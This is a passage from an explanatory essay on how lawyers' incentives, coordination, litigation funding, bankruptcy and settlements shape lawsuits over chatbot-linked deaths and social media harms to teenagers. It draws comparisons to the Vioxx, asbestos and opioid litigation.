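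A defendant can also look for the plaintiffs' firm that will settle for the least, a practice known as a reverse auction. When several firms file class actions over the same conduct, the defendant can settle with any one of them, and a judge's approval makes the settlement binding on everyone in the class. Suppose one firm has spent $5 million preparing for trial and won't settle for less than $60 million, while a rival that has spent $200,000 would accept $10 million. With a 25% fee, the rival collects $2.5 million for very little work. The defendant saves $50 million, and the firm that prepared for trial may get nothing.

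Gilles and Friedman accept that reverse auctions are a real threat to deterrence. They cite a report about one lawyer who had an expensive case headed for trial and spent two years flying to courts in Florida, Illinois and Texas to fight off other firms' settlements. The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 moved many class actions into federal court, where a panel of judges can bring similar cases together. Gilles and Friedman expected this to make reverse auctions less common without ending them.

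The risk of being undercut also discourages lawyers from looking for wrongdoing. Coffee compares a lawyer who discovers a violation to a prospector who can't stake a legal claim to what he finds. Such a lawyer does best to settle quickly, before other lawyers get involved, or to wait for a government agency to investigate and then file a similar suit.

Class actions over privacy or fake images are the most exposed of the AI cases, because a rival firm could file an overlapping suit and settle it. The chatbot death cases are safer in this respect, since one family's settlement does not bind another family. But Coffee notes that a defendant facing many separate suits can try to bring the weakest to trial first, then use its victories to settle the rest for less.

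### Does it matter who gets the money?

Gilles and Friedman think that most of the worry about agency costs is misplaced. They agree that class action lawyers are entrepreneurs who put their own profit first, but they don't think this is a problem when each victim has lost very little. Fewer than 1% of class members leave to sue separately, and many never claim the money they are owed. Gilles and Friedman care mainly that the company pays for the harm. In the worm example, the developer compares the cost of containment with what it expects to pay, which is the same whether the money goes to the victims, their lawyers or a charity.

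This argument covers only class actions over small claims, not mass torts. Someone who needs lifelong care after an injury has an obvious interest in who receives the money. The point about deterrence still applies to mass torts, but a fee that takes most of the recovery would be much harder to defend.

Fitzpatrick reaches a similar conclusion, starting from the conservative view that private enforcement is better than government regulation. By his count, lawyers receive 15% of all the money defendants pay in class settlements. The average fee is 25%, but judges award smaller percentages in the biggest cases. Fitzpatrick would pay class lawyers more, and the effort model partly supports this. In the model, raising the lawyer's share from 15% to a third increases the defendant's payment from $30 million to about $67 million, and the class's part of it from $25.5 million to about $44 million.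 But if the value of the largest cases depends more on how many people were hurt than on how hard the lawyers work, a higher percentage in those cases would mostly move money from the class to the lawyers.

Beisner objects that a law enforcer should not profit personally from decisions about whom to pursue. He compares class lawyers to self-appointed police officers who stop drivers, speeding or not, and let them go in return for a payment. Fitzpatrick answers that government lawyers earn the same salary whatever they do and may favour political donors, and that judges can use their control over fees to restrain private lawyers. He also cites five studies in which corporate wrongdoing fell as the threat of class actions rose. Four concern securities fraud and one antitrust, so they provide little evidence about physical injuries.

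Both replies work well against the complaint that lawyers keep too much of what they win, but they are less help when a lawyer's self-interest reduces the total recovered. In Gilles and Friedman's own example, lawyers accept $100 million for a case worth $750 million because a bigger settlement would not raise their fee. The loss is an agency cost even if a badly designed fee rule causes it. Higher fee percentages would reduce this loss, but they wouldn't stop a reverse auction. The low-bidding firm in the example above would earn $3.3 million instead of $2.5 million for settling the class's claims for too little.

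A settlement can also raise the defendant's payment without changing its conduct. Suppose a company expects to earn $40 million from an unsafe feature that will do $100 million of harm to future users. The plaintiffs ask for damages and a court order to remove the feature. The company offers another $10 million if they drop the request for the order. A lawyer who takes 25% of the recovery gains $2.5 million by accepting, and would earn nothing from the order. If r is 0.2, the company expects to pay $20 million for the future harm, so it keeps the feature and still gains $10 million after both payments.

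If the company had expected to pay for all the future harm, it would have removed the feature without a court order. Court orders matter most when r is low, which is also when a company gains the most by paying to avoid one. Gilles and Friedman recognise this danger and want judges to be suspicious when class lawyers drop a request for an order. In an individual injury suit, however, an adult plaintiff can usually settle without a judge's approval.

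### When the client and the public want different things

Even if a lawyer cared only about the client, safety could still suffer, because clients often want something different from what would protect other people.

Suppose a family's child died after long conversations with a chatbot, and the developer offers the family a choice of two settlements. It would pay $8 million if the family keeps the documents secret and asks for no changes. Alternatively, it would pay $6 million, publish the documents and have human reviewers look at dangerous conversations, which would prevent $10 million of harm to other users. Many families would choose the $8 million, and they might also want to keep their child's messages out of a public trial. A lawyer who put the other users first would be betraying the client.

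The extra $2 million is a cost to the developer, so it deters a little. But a developer pays for secrecy mainly because it expects publicity to bring more claims. If secrecy saves it $5 million in later suits, it can pay this family the extra $2 million and still save $3 million. Part of the family's gain then comes at the expense of later victims, who may never learn that they had a case.

Some clients care more about preventing another death than about money. Their interest is then much the same as the public's, but their lawyer's may not be, because a lawyer paid a third of the money recovered earns nothing from a court order to make the product safer. These clients can refuse every settlement offer that leaves the product unchanged, but it may be harder to find a lawyer who will finance the case on those terms.

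Organisations that sue for a cause can want a different outcome from the clients they represent. Coffee notes that in American school desegregation cases, black parents sometimes preferred better schools and a choice of where to send their children, while the groups representing them were committed to mandatory busing and to removing every sign of past segregation. Neither side wanted a cheap settlement. Coffee thought the client's objectives should not always control the litigation, but that is hard to reconcile with the ordinary rule that clients decide whether to settle.

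A promise of change does not always help the public either. Coffee warned in 1987 that defendants in mass torts might offer highly visible relief in return for a much larger cut in what they paid. An AI developer could, for example, announce a $5 million safety programme that did very little and save $50 million in damages. The lawyers could call this a victory for the public, and only someone who knew the product well could tell whether they were right.

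Before any dispute begins, clients can also give up something that protects other people by accepting terms of use that rule out class actions. Gilles and Friedman argue that such waivers should not count even when customers understand them, since the class action "is not the individual consumer's procedure to waive". In the earlier example, two million users lost $50 each and a class action had a 5% chance of success. After the lawyer's 25% fee, the right to take part was worth less than $2 to each user. The developer's expectation that a large group could sue protects users more than that right does, and one person's waiver barely affects it. Each user can therefore reasonably accept the terms, but once they all have, the developer no longer expects to pay an average of $5 million for the suit.

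## How mass torts are organised and settled

A handful of lawyers usually run all the cases in a mass tort, even when there are thousands. The litigation over the painkiller Vioxx is a good example because it went through every stage. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a clinical trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to end about 27,000 lawsuits. The ChatGPT cases in California are at a much earlier stage and only recently got lead lawyers.

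### Finding clients and paying for the wait

Mass tort firms find clients through advertising and referrals, and they can make money even if most of those clients get nothing. Suppose a firm spends $3,000 to sign each client, and successful claims settle for an average of $60,000. A one-third fee on a successful claim is $20,000, so the firm breaks even if 15% of its clients get paid. It profits by signing many clients, and has little reason to check each claim carefully first. Advertising therefore brings in people with weak claims as well as real victims who would not otherwise have sued.

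Firms that sue AI developers still seem to choose cases one at a time. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law estimates in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026) that about 250 people have contacted her organisation about chatbots since May 2024. It and its partners have brought about 22 suits against OpenAI and Character.AI, fewer than one for every ten of those people. Some of the others described lost sleep or emotional dependency, which would be hard to litigate profitably. Another firm, Edelson PC (2026), offers free case reviews and advertises that it filed the first lawsuit in every major category of AI harm, a record that helps it attract clients.

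Plaintiffs' firms pay their costs for years before they collect a fee, so many borrow from litigation funders. American commercial funders managed about $16 billion in 2024, according to Westfleet Advisors, which surveys the industry. This money can stop a rich defendant from outlasting the plaintiffs, but it can also make the plaintiffs' lawyers impatient to settle. For example, a firm that borrowed $10 million at 20% interest might prefer to settle its cases for $75 million after three years rather than $105 million after six, because its debt grows while it waits.

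| | Settle after 3 years | Settle after 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant pays | $75m | $105m |
| Clients receive | $50m | $70m |
| Firm's one-third fee | $25m | $35m |
| Firm owes the lender | $17.3m | $29.9m |
| Firm keeps | $7.7m | $5.1m |

The firm does better by settling early, although waiting would bring its clients another $20 million. The lender earns more from the later settlement, provided the firm can still repay.

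A similar problem arose in the Agent Orange litigation, where six of the veterans' lawyers each put up $200,000 in return for three times that amount from the legal fees. Their return would have been the same however long the case took, so they had a reason to settle quickly. A federal appeals court threw out the arrangement in 1987, but the case had already settled for $180 million on the eve of trial.

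### Bringing the cases before one judge

In federal courts, a panel of judges can send similar suits from around the country to a single judge for everything before trial, a process called multidistrict litigation (MDL). California's equivalent for state cases, a judicial council coordination proceeding (JCCP), can also cover the trials.

The Social Media Victims Law Center and its partners asked to coordinate eight ChatGPT cases on 14 November 2025, eight days after filing seven of them. In their petition, attached to the San Francisco Superior Court order, they estimated that preparing the cases would require testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. If each case needed the same 20 employees, preparing the cases separately would require 160 employee interviews. The lawyers also argued that coordination would make a settlement easier to reach, and said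 they were investigating dozens of other potential claims.

OpenAI supported the petition. A defendant can save money by answering the same questions only once, and it may also benefit from the delay. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy halted the cases until a coordination judge took over, which made OpenAI's separate pending motion for a pause unnecessary.

Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that Murphy granted coordination over one plaintiffs' lawyer's objections. The two plaintiffs who opposed it, Adam Raine's father and First County Bank, were clients of Edelson PC. The bank represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her. Murphy's order does not give their reasons, but the Raines had sued ten weeks before the seven later plaintiffs and risked losing the chance to go to trial first. Jay Edelson, the firm's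 founder, told Lawdragon (2026) that other firms generally undervalue cases, and that a jury win in a teen suicide case would have "huge impacts on OpenAI". A lawyer with one strong case gains from a quick trial, but one with seven cases and dozens more on the way may gain more from enlarging the group of cases.

Coordination also makes each ruling more important. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service", according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). All the plaintiffs could lose their strict liability claims at once if the judge accepts that ChatGPT is not a product, but their bargaining position would improve if he rejects the argument.

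But a state proceeding can't include suits filed in federal court, and rival firms have sued in both over the same murder-suicide. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Fortune (2025) reported that Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in state court on 11 December. Edelson PC brought that suit, the First County Bank case. Eighteen days later, Hagens Berman sued in federal court for Soelberg's estate.

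OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal suit. It argued that the plaintiffs were shopping for a favourable court and trying to collect twice for the same events, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned mainly that the duty to warn depends on which risks a company knows about, and that OpenAI might have known more about the risk of suicide than about the risk to other people, or the reverse (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

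OpenAI now has to defend itself in both state and federal court. Two teams of plaintiffs' lawyers have to pay to investigate many of the same facts, but neither can settle the other's claims for too little, as a rival firm could in a class action. A federal judge can rule on ChatGPT's design while the state cases wait. Edelson PC's first seven suits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, filed in April 2026, are also in federal court.

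### The lead lawyers and their fee

A judge can't manage a case with dozens of firms each making decisions, so a few lawyers take charge of the evidence, the arguments and any settlement talks. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team that the plaintiffs' lawyers had jointly proposed for the ChatGPT cases. The team has four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Schulman told the lawyers to avoid duplication and delay, and said he would restructure the team if they failed to cooperate.

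That makes 11 positions. The litigation had 19 suits, according to The Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. Rachel Lanier had already worked on the talc and opioid litigation and co-led the trial team in a social media case against Meta and YouTube. Her firm's founder, Mark Lanier, won the first Vioxx verdict. The same lawyers recur in other mass torts. In the federal social media litigation, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *MDL Case Mgmt Order No. 9 Adjustments to Plaintiffs Leadership* made Chris Seeger, a former leader of the Vioxx plaintiffs, settlement counsel and left the daily work to two co-leads.

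Lead lawyers do work that helps everyone's clients, so courts usually award them a common-benefit fee, a percentage of every settlement in the group. Without it, each firm would have a reason to wait for another to question the witnesses. In the Vioxx litigation, Judge Eldon Fallon generally limited legal fees to 32% of a client's award and set the common-benefit fee at 6.5%, which came out of the 32%. A client with a $100,000 award would pay $32,000 in fees, with $6,500 going to the common fund and $25,500 to the client's own lawyer. The fund came to about $315 million.

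A fee like this gives lead lawyers a strong interest in a high total. They also earn more when there are more clients, because they get a percentage even on clients whom other firms recruited. They have much less reason to care how the total is divided among those clients.

Elizabeth Burch, a law professor at the University of Georgia, and Margaret Williams studied who gets these jobs in *Repeat Players in Multidistrict Litigation* (2017). They identified the lead lawyers in all 73 product liability and sales practice MDLs pending in May 2013. Lawyers who led more than one of these proceedings held more than 60% of the plaintiffs' leadership positions, and five lawyers were at the centre of the network on every measure they used. Burch and Williams then read the publicly available settlements, excluding class actions. Every settlement had at least one term that helped the defendant end the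 litigation, and nearly all had terms that increased the lead lawyers' common-benefit fees.

Repeat lawyers may have good reasons to bargain this way. A defendant who trusts them to get plaintiffs to accept a settlement may pay more, and judges want lead lawyers with the money and experience to finish a long case. Burch and Williams had few settlements to examine and almost none negotiated without repeat players, so they couldn't tell whether newcomers would have done better. But lawyers who expect to face the same opponents in the next mass tort have an interest in staying on good terms with them, as well as in serving their current clients.

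### How the Vioxx settlement worked

Juries decided fewer than 20 Vioxx cases before the settlement, and Merck won roughly two thirds of them. In the first, in Texas in August 2005, the jury awarded $253 million to a user's widow. State limits on punitive damages would have cut this to about $26 million, and an appeals court later overturned the verdict. Both sides can use such early trials, known as bellwethers, to estimate what the other cases are worth, though the estimate may be poor if each side has picked its strongest cases. A big early verdict benefits every plaintiff's lawyer, but a defendant can prevent one by settling its most dangerous cases before they reach a jury.

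After three years of litigation, Merck wanted to settle. It had spent more than $1 billion on its defence and still faced thousands of trials. It offered $4.85 billion, to be divided according to each person's injury, age, length of use and other risk factors. Merck could withdraw if fewer than 85% of the eligible claimants in any of several groups signed up.

Merck's deal also required any lawyer who enrolled clients to recommend it to all of his or her eligible clients and, as far as ethics rules allowed, to stop representing anyone who refused. Suppose a lawyer had 1,000 clients who would receive an average of $100,000 each under the deal. At a 32% fee, the lawyer would earn $32 million. If 50 of those clients had unusually strong cases, worth $500,000 each at trial, winning all 50 would earn the lawyer $8 million before costs. But a lawyer who advised those 50 to refuse could not enrol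 the other 950, and would give up $30.4 million in fees from them.

Clients could still refuse, but they would then probably need a new lawyer, and most lawyers who knew the Vioxx litigation had signed up to the same deal. Judge Fallon also required people who stayed out to produce an expert's report on the cause of their injury. More than 99% of eligible claimants eventually enrolled. In *Consent Versus Closure* (2011), the law professors Howard Erichson and Benjamin Zipursky argue that consent given in these conditions can't justify the settlement. In January 2008, after some lawyers objected, the two sides added a statement that lawyers should use their independent judgment for each client, but this didn't change the lawyers' financial incentives.

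The argument for such terms is that a defendant will pay more to end all the claims than to settle only some of them. Suppose 900 people have claims worth $50,000 each, another 100 have claims worth $550,000 each, and the defendant can't tell them apart. The claims are worth $100 million in total. If the defendant offers everyone $100,000 and lets them choose, only the 900 will accept. It then pays $90 million for claims worth $45 million and still faces the other $55 million, so it would do better to offer much less. With a rule that nearly everyone must join, it can afford to pay the full $100 million, but most of the 100 people with strong claims have to accept less than their claims are worth.

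This trade can be good for deterrence, which depends on the total paid rather than how the victims divide it, but it can be unfair to particular clients. *Perceptions of Justice in Multidistrict Litigation* (Burch and Williams, 2022) surveyed 217 people, mostly women who had sued over pelvic mesh implants. Many said they did not understand what was happening in their case, and most were unhappy with their lawyers and the result. People with a grievance are more likely to volunteer for such a survey, so it can't show how common these complaints are.

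Merck paid for only a small part of the harm. David Graham, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If the harm averaged $500,000 a case, a low figure given that many people died, it came to between $44 billion and $70 billion. Based on the settlement, r, the share of harm paid, would then be 7% to 11%. This leaves out Merck's legal bills, a later $950 million settlement with the government and the loss of a drug that had sold $2.5 billion in a year. Those costs may have made other drug companies more careful, but victims' lawyers were responsible for only some of the costs.

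### Paying late, or through a bankruptcy court

A company also cares about when it will have to pay. In the worm example, better containment saved the developer $200,000 a year in expected settlements when r was 0.2. If the developer paid those settlements ten years later and discounted them at 15% a year, the saving would be worth only about $49,000 today, roughly the same as if r were 0.05 and there were no delay.

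With asbestos, the wait was much longer than ten years. Asbestos diseases usually appear 20 to 50 years after exposure. Company executives were privately discussing the danger in the 1930s, but no federal appeals court upheld a worker's product liability claim against the manufacturers until 1973. Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The trust that took over its claims was paying only 10% of their value by 1995, and cut this to 5% in 2001. Managers who had ignored the danger in the 1930s would have been retired or dead by then.

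The chatbot cases have moved much faster, because a suicide or a shooting follows soon after the conversations that allegedly caused it. Garcia settled 15 months after it was filed, but the ChatGPT cases have taken longer. Bernard and Hendrix report that the four private suits filed in San Francisco on 14 October 2026 should join the coordinated proceeding. McKool Smith, another trial firm, was brought into two of them, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). On 1 December, more than 15 months after the Raines sued, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the litigation as ongoing. None of the coordinated cases is known to have settled or gone to trial.

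A defendant can also try to end a mass tort through bankruptcy. Filing automatically stops most suits against the company, and the court can then approve a single plan that binds all the claimants, including those who voted against it. Johnson & Johnson tried this three times to resolve claims that its talc products caused cancer. In October 2021 it put the talc claims into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. An appeals court ended that attempt in January 2023 because the subsidiary could draw on about $61.5 billion of the parent's money and so was not in financial distress. A second filing, with an offer of $8.9 billion, failed in July 2023.

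The third attempt, in Texas in 2024, needed support from 75% of voting claimants, and Johnson & Johnson reported 83%. In March 2025 Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan, partly because lawyers had cast votes for clients without proper authority. Each claimant had one vote, however strong the claim, so a firm with 5,000 weak claims could outvote one with 1,000 strong ones. A bankruptcy vote can therefore make having many claims even more valuable to a law firm than an ordinary settlement does.

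Owners have sought the same protection without going bankrupt themselves. The Sackler family took about $11 billion out of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, before the company filed for bankruptcy in 2019. They offered up to $6 billion in return for an end to the civil suits against them. In June 2024, in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*, the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy court could not force this release on claimants who had not agreed to it. The ruling led the family to raise its offer to as much as $7 billion, but a judge did not approve a new plan until November 2025, almost 30 years after OxyContin came on the market.

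These rulings make it harder for a rich AI developer to get rid of injury claims through a subsidiary. They do much less to help people suing a start-up that really has run out of money after its founders and investors have been paid. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology in August 2024, two months before Megan Garcia sued, and hired the company's two founders. Garcia's lawyers also sued the founders and Google, which reduced the risk that the defendants would be unable to pay.

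### What the Character.AI settlement left unknown

Google and Character.AI settled families' suits over alleged injuries to minors in January 2026. A Character.AI spokesperson later described the deal to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism as "a comprehensive settlement of all claims". The amount and how the two companies divided it are confidential. There is no public sign of a safety commitment that a court could enforce.

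Calvert quotes a joint statement in which Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center said the company had "taken innovative and decisive steps with regard to AI safety and teens" and would urge others in the industry to adopt similar standards. The spokesperson repeated this almost word for word in July. Praise from the firm that sued over a child's death helps a company more than its own assurances do, but it isn't known whether Character.AI bargained for the statement.

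The settlement also ended the chance of a jury verdict in Garcia, which was due for trial in November 2026. An appeal could have produced a ruling, binding on federal courts in three states, on whether a chatbot app is a product and whether the First Amendment protects its output. Other lawyers can still cite Judge Conway's decision, but other judges don't have to follow it. No court decided whether Google was liable as a component maker, which could matter to Microsoft and other companies that supply money or computing power to AI developers.

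A trial would probably have made public some of what Character.AI's engineers knew about the risks to children, and when. The lawyers could still use some of what they had learned. In their petition to coordinate the ChatGPT cases, they wrote that the Raine complaint "built in large part on" the findings and claims in the Character.AI litigation. Fees from the settlement may also help pay for the next suits. The families avoided a painful trial they might have lost.

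Secret settlements make it harder to estimate what later cases are worth. Edelson told Lawdragon that his side had no comparable settlements to look at when it negotiated with Anthropic over pirated books. That settlement is public, so anyone negotiating a similar copyright case can now start from $3,000 a book. The Social Media Victims Law Center knows what the Character.AI defendants paid over a teenager's death, which should help it judge an offer from OpenAI. Families with other lawyers don't know that figure, and neither do other developers trying to estimate what they might have to pay over a death.

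## What the social media cases of 2026 won, and for whom

No jury is known to have decided whether a chatbot caused a death, but juries have started to decide similar claims about social media. Families, school districts and state governments accuse Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap of designing apps that keep children hooked and damage their mental health. Some of the lawyers also work on the ChatGPT cases, including Rachel Lanier and the Social Media Victims Law Center. The main results of 2026 were:

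| Result | Who sued | Money | Changes to the apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, March | One young woman | $6m | None |
| New Mexico rulings, March and August | The state | $942m | Time limit, warnings, chatbot restrictions |
| Meta settlement, August | 51 attorneys general | $12bn, rising to about $17.1bn | Time limits, night-time block, age checks, outside audit |
| TikTok settlement, September | Alabama | $116m, rising to $300m | Similar to Meta's, but weaker |

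### One verdict and thousands of claims

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube. The 20-year-old plaintiff, K.G.M., testified that her childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health problems, according to the Associated Press' *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% from Meta and 30% from Google. It also found that both companies had acted with malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, split the same way (Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026)).

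After a trial of almost eight weeks, the jury found negligence by a vote of 10–2. California requires nine of twelve votes, so two more dissenters would have left K.G.M. without a verdict.

In its *Verdict Form* (2026), the Los Angeles Superior Court asked jurors whether YouTube was negligent in its "design or operation", and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. Neither question depends on whether YouTube is a product. Families suing OpenAI could therefore make the same negligence claim if their judge decides that ChatGPT is a service. Chat logs may give them better evidence of causation than K.G.M. had, whose injury built up over years on more than one app.

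Meta and Google both said they would appeal. One juror said the jury had wanted the companies "to feel it", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). But Meta's share of the award was only $4.2 million, or about half an hour's profit. Its later settlement with the states will cost about three months' profit, according to Jackson's *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (2026).

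The verdict matters mainly for what it implies about other claims. A one-third fee on $6 million is $2 million, which may not cover the cost of an eight-week trial against two of the world's richest companies. But suppose 3,000 other people have similar claims, each with a 50% chance of winning the same $2.1 million in compensation from Meta. Meta's expected liability would be about $3.2 billion before punitive damages. The figure could be much lower, because K.G.M.'s case may have been stronger than most and an appeals court could still overturn the verdict.

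Individuals and school districts have thousands of suits pending, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Meta's settlement with the states doesn't affect those suits. But it did cancel trials that 25 more states were expecting, so future bellwether trials in the federal litigation will mostly have to test the claims of individuals and school districts.

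### What the states won

New Mexico won its case against Meta the day before the Los Angeles verdict. The jury found thousands of violations, each counted separately towards a $375 million penalty, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Meta said it disagreed with the verdict. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm to young people. He also required it to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, put warnings on its platforms and restrict AI chatbots.

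The largest case went to trial in Oakland on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as the plaintiffs. Eight days later Meta settled with 51 state and territorial attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed payments at $12 billion. States can spend the money on things like after-school programmes and youth mental health, but none of the listed uses is compensation for particular children, who would have to sue for themselves.

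Meta will limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default, and only a parent can change the limit. It will also block them between midnight and 6 a.m., stop notifications during school hours and hide "like" counts by default. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), Meta has six months to make the product changes and a year to start telling children under 13, teenagers and adults apart.

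An independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of attorneys general must both approve, will check Meta's compliance. The auditor can look at raw data and internal documents, interview staff and report concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the agreement as a court judgment on the day the parties filed it, so the states can ask a court to enforce it. The Character.AI settlement has no publicly known equivalent.

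The payments run for up to ten years, which lowers their present cost to Meta. If Meta paid the $12 billion in ten equal yearly instalments, starting in a year's time, they would cost about $7.4 billion today at a discount rate of 10% a year.

### Paying states to bring in competitors

Meta owes the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by "substantively equivalent obligations" and take on comparable payments. Meta would then also tighten its own rules, for example by cutting the default limit to one hour a day.

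A good argument for a clause like this is that a teenager locked out of Instagram after two hours can open TikTok instead. If only one app has a limit, Meta may lose users without the teenager benefiting much. Meta (2026) made the same point when it announced the deal and called on TikTok and YouTube to match it.

But the clause also gives state officials a financial interest in spreading terms that Meta helped to write. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) calls the clause a bounty for imposing rules on competitors and reports finding no precedent for it. The average attorney general in the deal stands to collect about $235 million, or $333 million with the extra payments. The extra $98 million rewards attorneys general for imposing terms like Meta's on Snap or YouTube, even if different terms would make those platforms safer.

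TikTok's settlement with Alabama went further, giving the state $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle too. If Keller is right that TikTok's product commitments are weaker than Meta's, Alabama could more than double its money by helping to spread a weaker deal. This resembles a reverse auction in a class action, except that Alabama can't bind anyone else, so a state that thinks TikTok's terms are too weak can still sue.

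States have turned down such offers before. Florida refused to join the Meta settlement, and its attorney general accused the states that joined of settling for "peanuts". Texas made its own deal with Meta for $1 billion, several times the average.

An AI developer might offer a similar arrangement. A developer might cite competition as a reason for releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, and a settlement that bound all the leading developers to the same tests would weaken that excuse. However, the first developer to settle would strongly influence which tests those were.

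### Arguments over Meta's new rules

Many of the critics work on child safety. Meta only has to offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised, and few people change their default settings. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, points out that Instagram's chief testified that it was hard to get teenagers to choose its "Take a Break" feature. Meta had introduced a chronological feed three years earlier to comply with European law, so this may have been a small concession. The settlement also leaves infinite scroll in place.

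Emory University law professor Matthew Lawrence called the deal a Trojan horse in Hendrix (2026), *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*. He expects companies to try to steer regulation they see coming, and thinks the new rules could keep out smaller platforms that don't depend on maximising engagement. Others worry that age checks will make Meta collect more data about everyone. The auditor's reports will probably stay confidential, so parents may never see how well the protections work.

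Jackson also quotes supporters of the deal. Holly Grosshans of the advocacy group Common Sense Media said it included many of the protections her group had fought for, although she would have preferred the trial to continue so the public could hear more evidence. Laura Marquez-Garrett of the Social Media Victims Law Center thought the product changes would matter more than the money. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, says only that neither side gets everything it wants from a settlement.

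The First Amendment makes the deal harder to judge. Keller argues that it bars many of the child safety laws states have proposed, and that settlements let officials get the same results without passing a law that courts might strike down. Settlements could be useful in AI cases, where developers are likely to raise free speech defences against court orders. But they also let officials and a company agree on rules for millions of users who have no say in them and may be unable to challenge them.

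### Who obtained the design changes

K.G.M. directly won only money, while New Mexico and the settling states also won new rules for the apps. It is less clear whether the states could have won those rules without the private suits.

Private plaintiffs may have helped the states. The states' main case was part of the same federal proceeding as the suits by families and school districts, so the two groups could share some of the work of gathering evidence. The Los Angeles verdict also showed that a jury would blame an app's design for a teenager's illness, and Meta settled with the states five months later.

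However, the timing suggests that the private verdict was not decisive. The states began their own investigation in 2021, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice. Meta and the states said in their *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026) that they had been discussing a settlement for more than two years, so the talks began well before any of the 2026 verdicts. New Mexico's $375 million penalty was also a much bigger warning than an award of $6 million. According to Grosshans, Meta settled because the states' own trial could have exposed more internal evidence and put its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the witness stand. The private cases probably raised the price of a deal that the states were already negotiating.

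The public deals may also help private plaintiffs. Shahid suggests that Meta's new safeguards could become a technical standard of care. A family suing another platform could then argue that a reasonable company would have locked teenagers out at night, because Meta does. If a state persuaded one AI developer to have staff review dangerous conversations, families could make the same argument against developers that had no such review.

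### Private lawyers in public suits

An attorney general can ask for design changes without worrying about a fee, but the lawyers doing the work may not be able to. States often hire private firms to bring large cases for a share of the proceeds, a practice that grew quickly when they sued the tobacco companies in the late 1990s. Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* (2025) found that Edelson PC, which represents the Raine family, typically works for states on a 20% fee. Edelson helped Minnesota and Utah sue TikTok, and Motley Rice represents states suing Meta and Snap.

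This brings back part of the agency problem. Suppose a state could accept $50 million less in return for the company turning off personalised feeds by default. A law firm on a 20% fee would lose $10 million in fees by recommending the trade. Texas agreed a $1.38 billion privacy settlement with Google in 2025 that required no change to Google's business practices, and the state's outside law firm, Norton Rose Fulbright, stood to earn up to $371 million.

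That doesn't show that the fee caused Texas to accept weak terms. Motley Rice's clients included states suing Meta, and the Meta settlement contains many design changes. The attorney general still makes the final decision and usually has to face voters, who may care about safer apps. But voters also notice large settlements, which may be why officials advertised $17 billion when Meta had guaranteed only $12 billion.

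Outside firms influence which cases states bring. Douglas Gansler, a former attorney general of Maryland, told Bloomberg Government that firms "always shop cases to the AGs" and attend their conferences to pitch cases. A firm that relies on its fees will naturally pitch cases against companies that can pay. But without outside help, some states could hardly sue. Nebraska's attorney general said his consumer protection team had six or seven lawyers on any given day, and a year later his state was one of eight to sue OpenAI.

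### The states' cases against OpenAI

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. It also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers the community. Florida wants damages, a court order, OpenAI's profits from the conduct and up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

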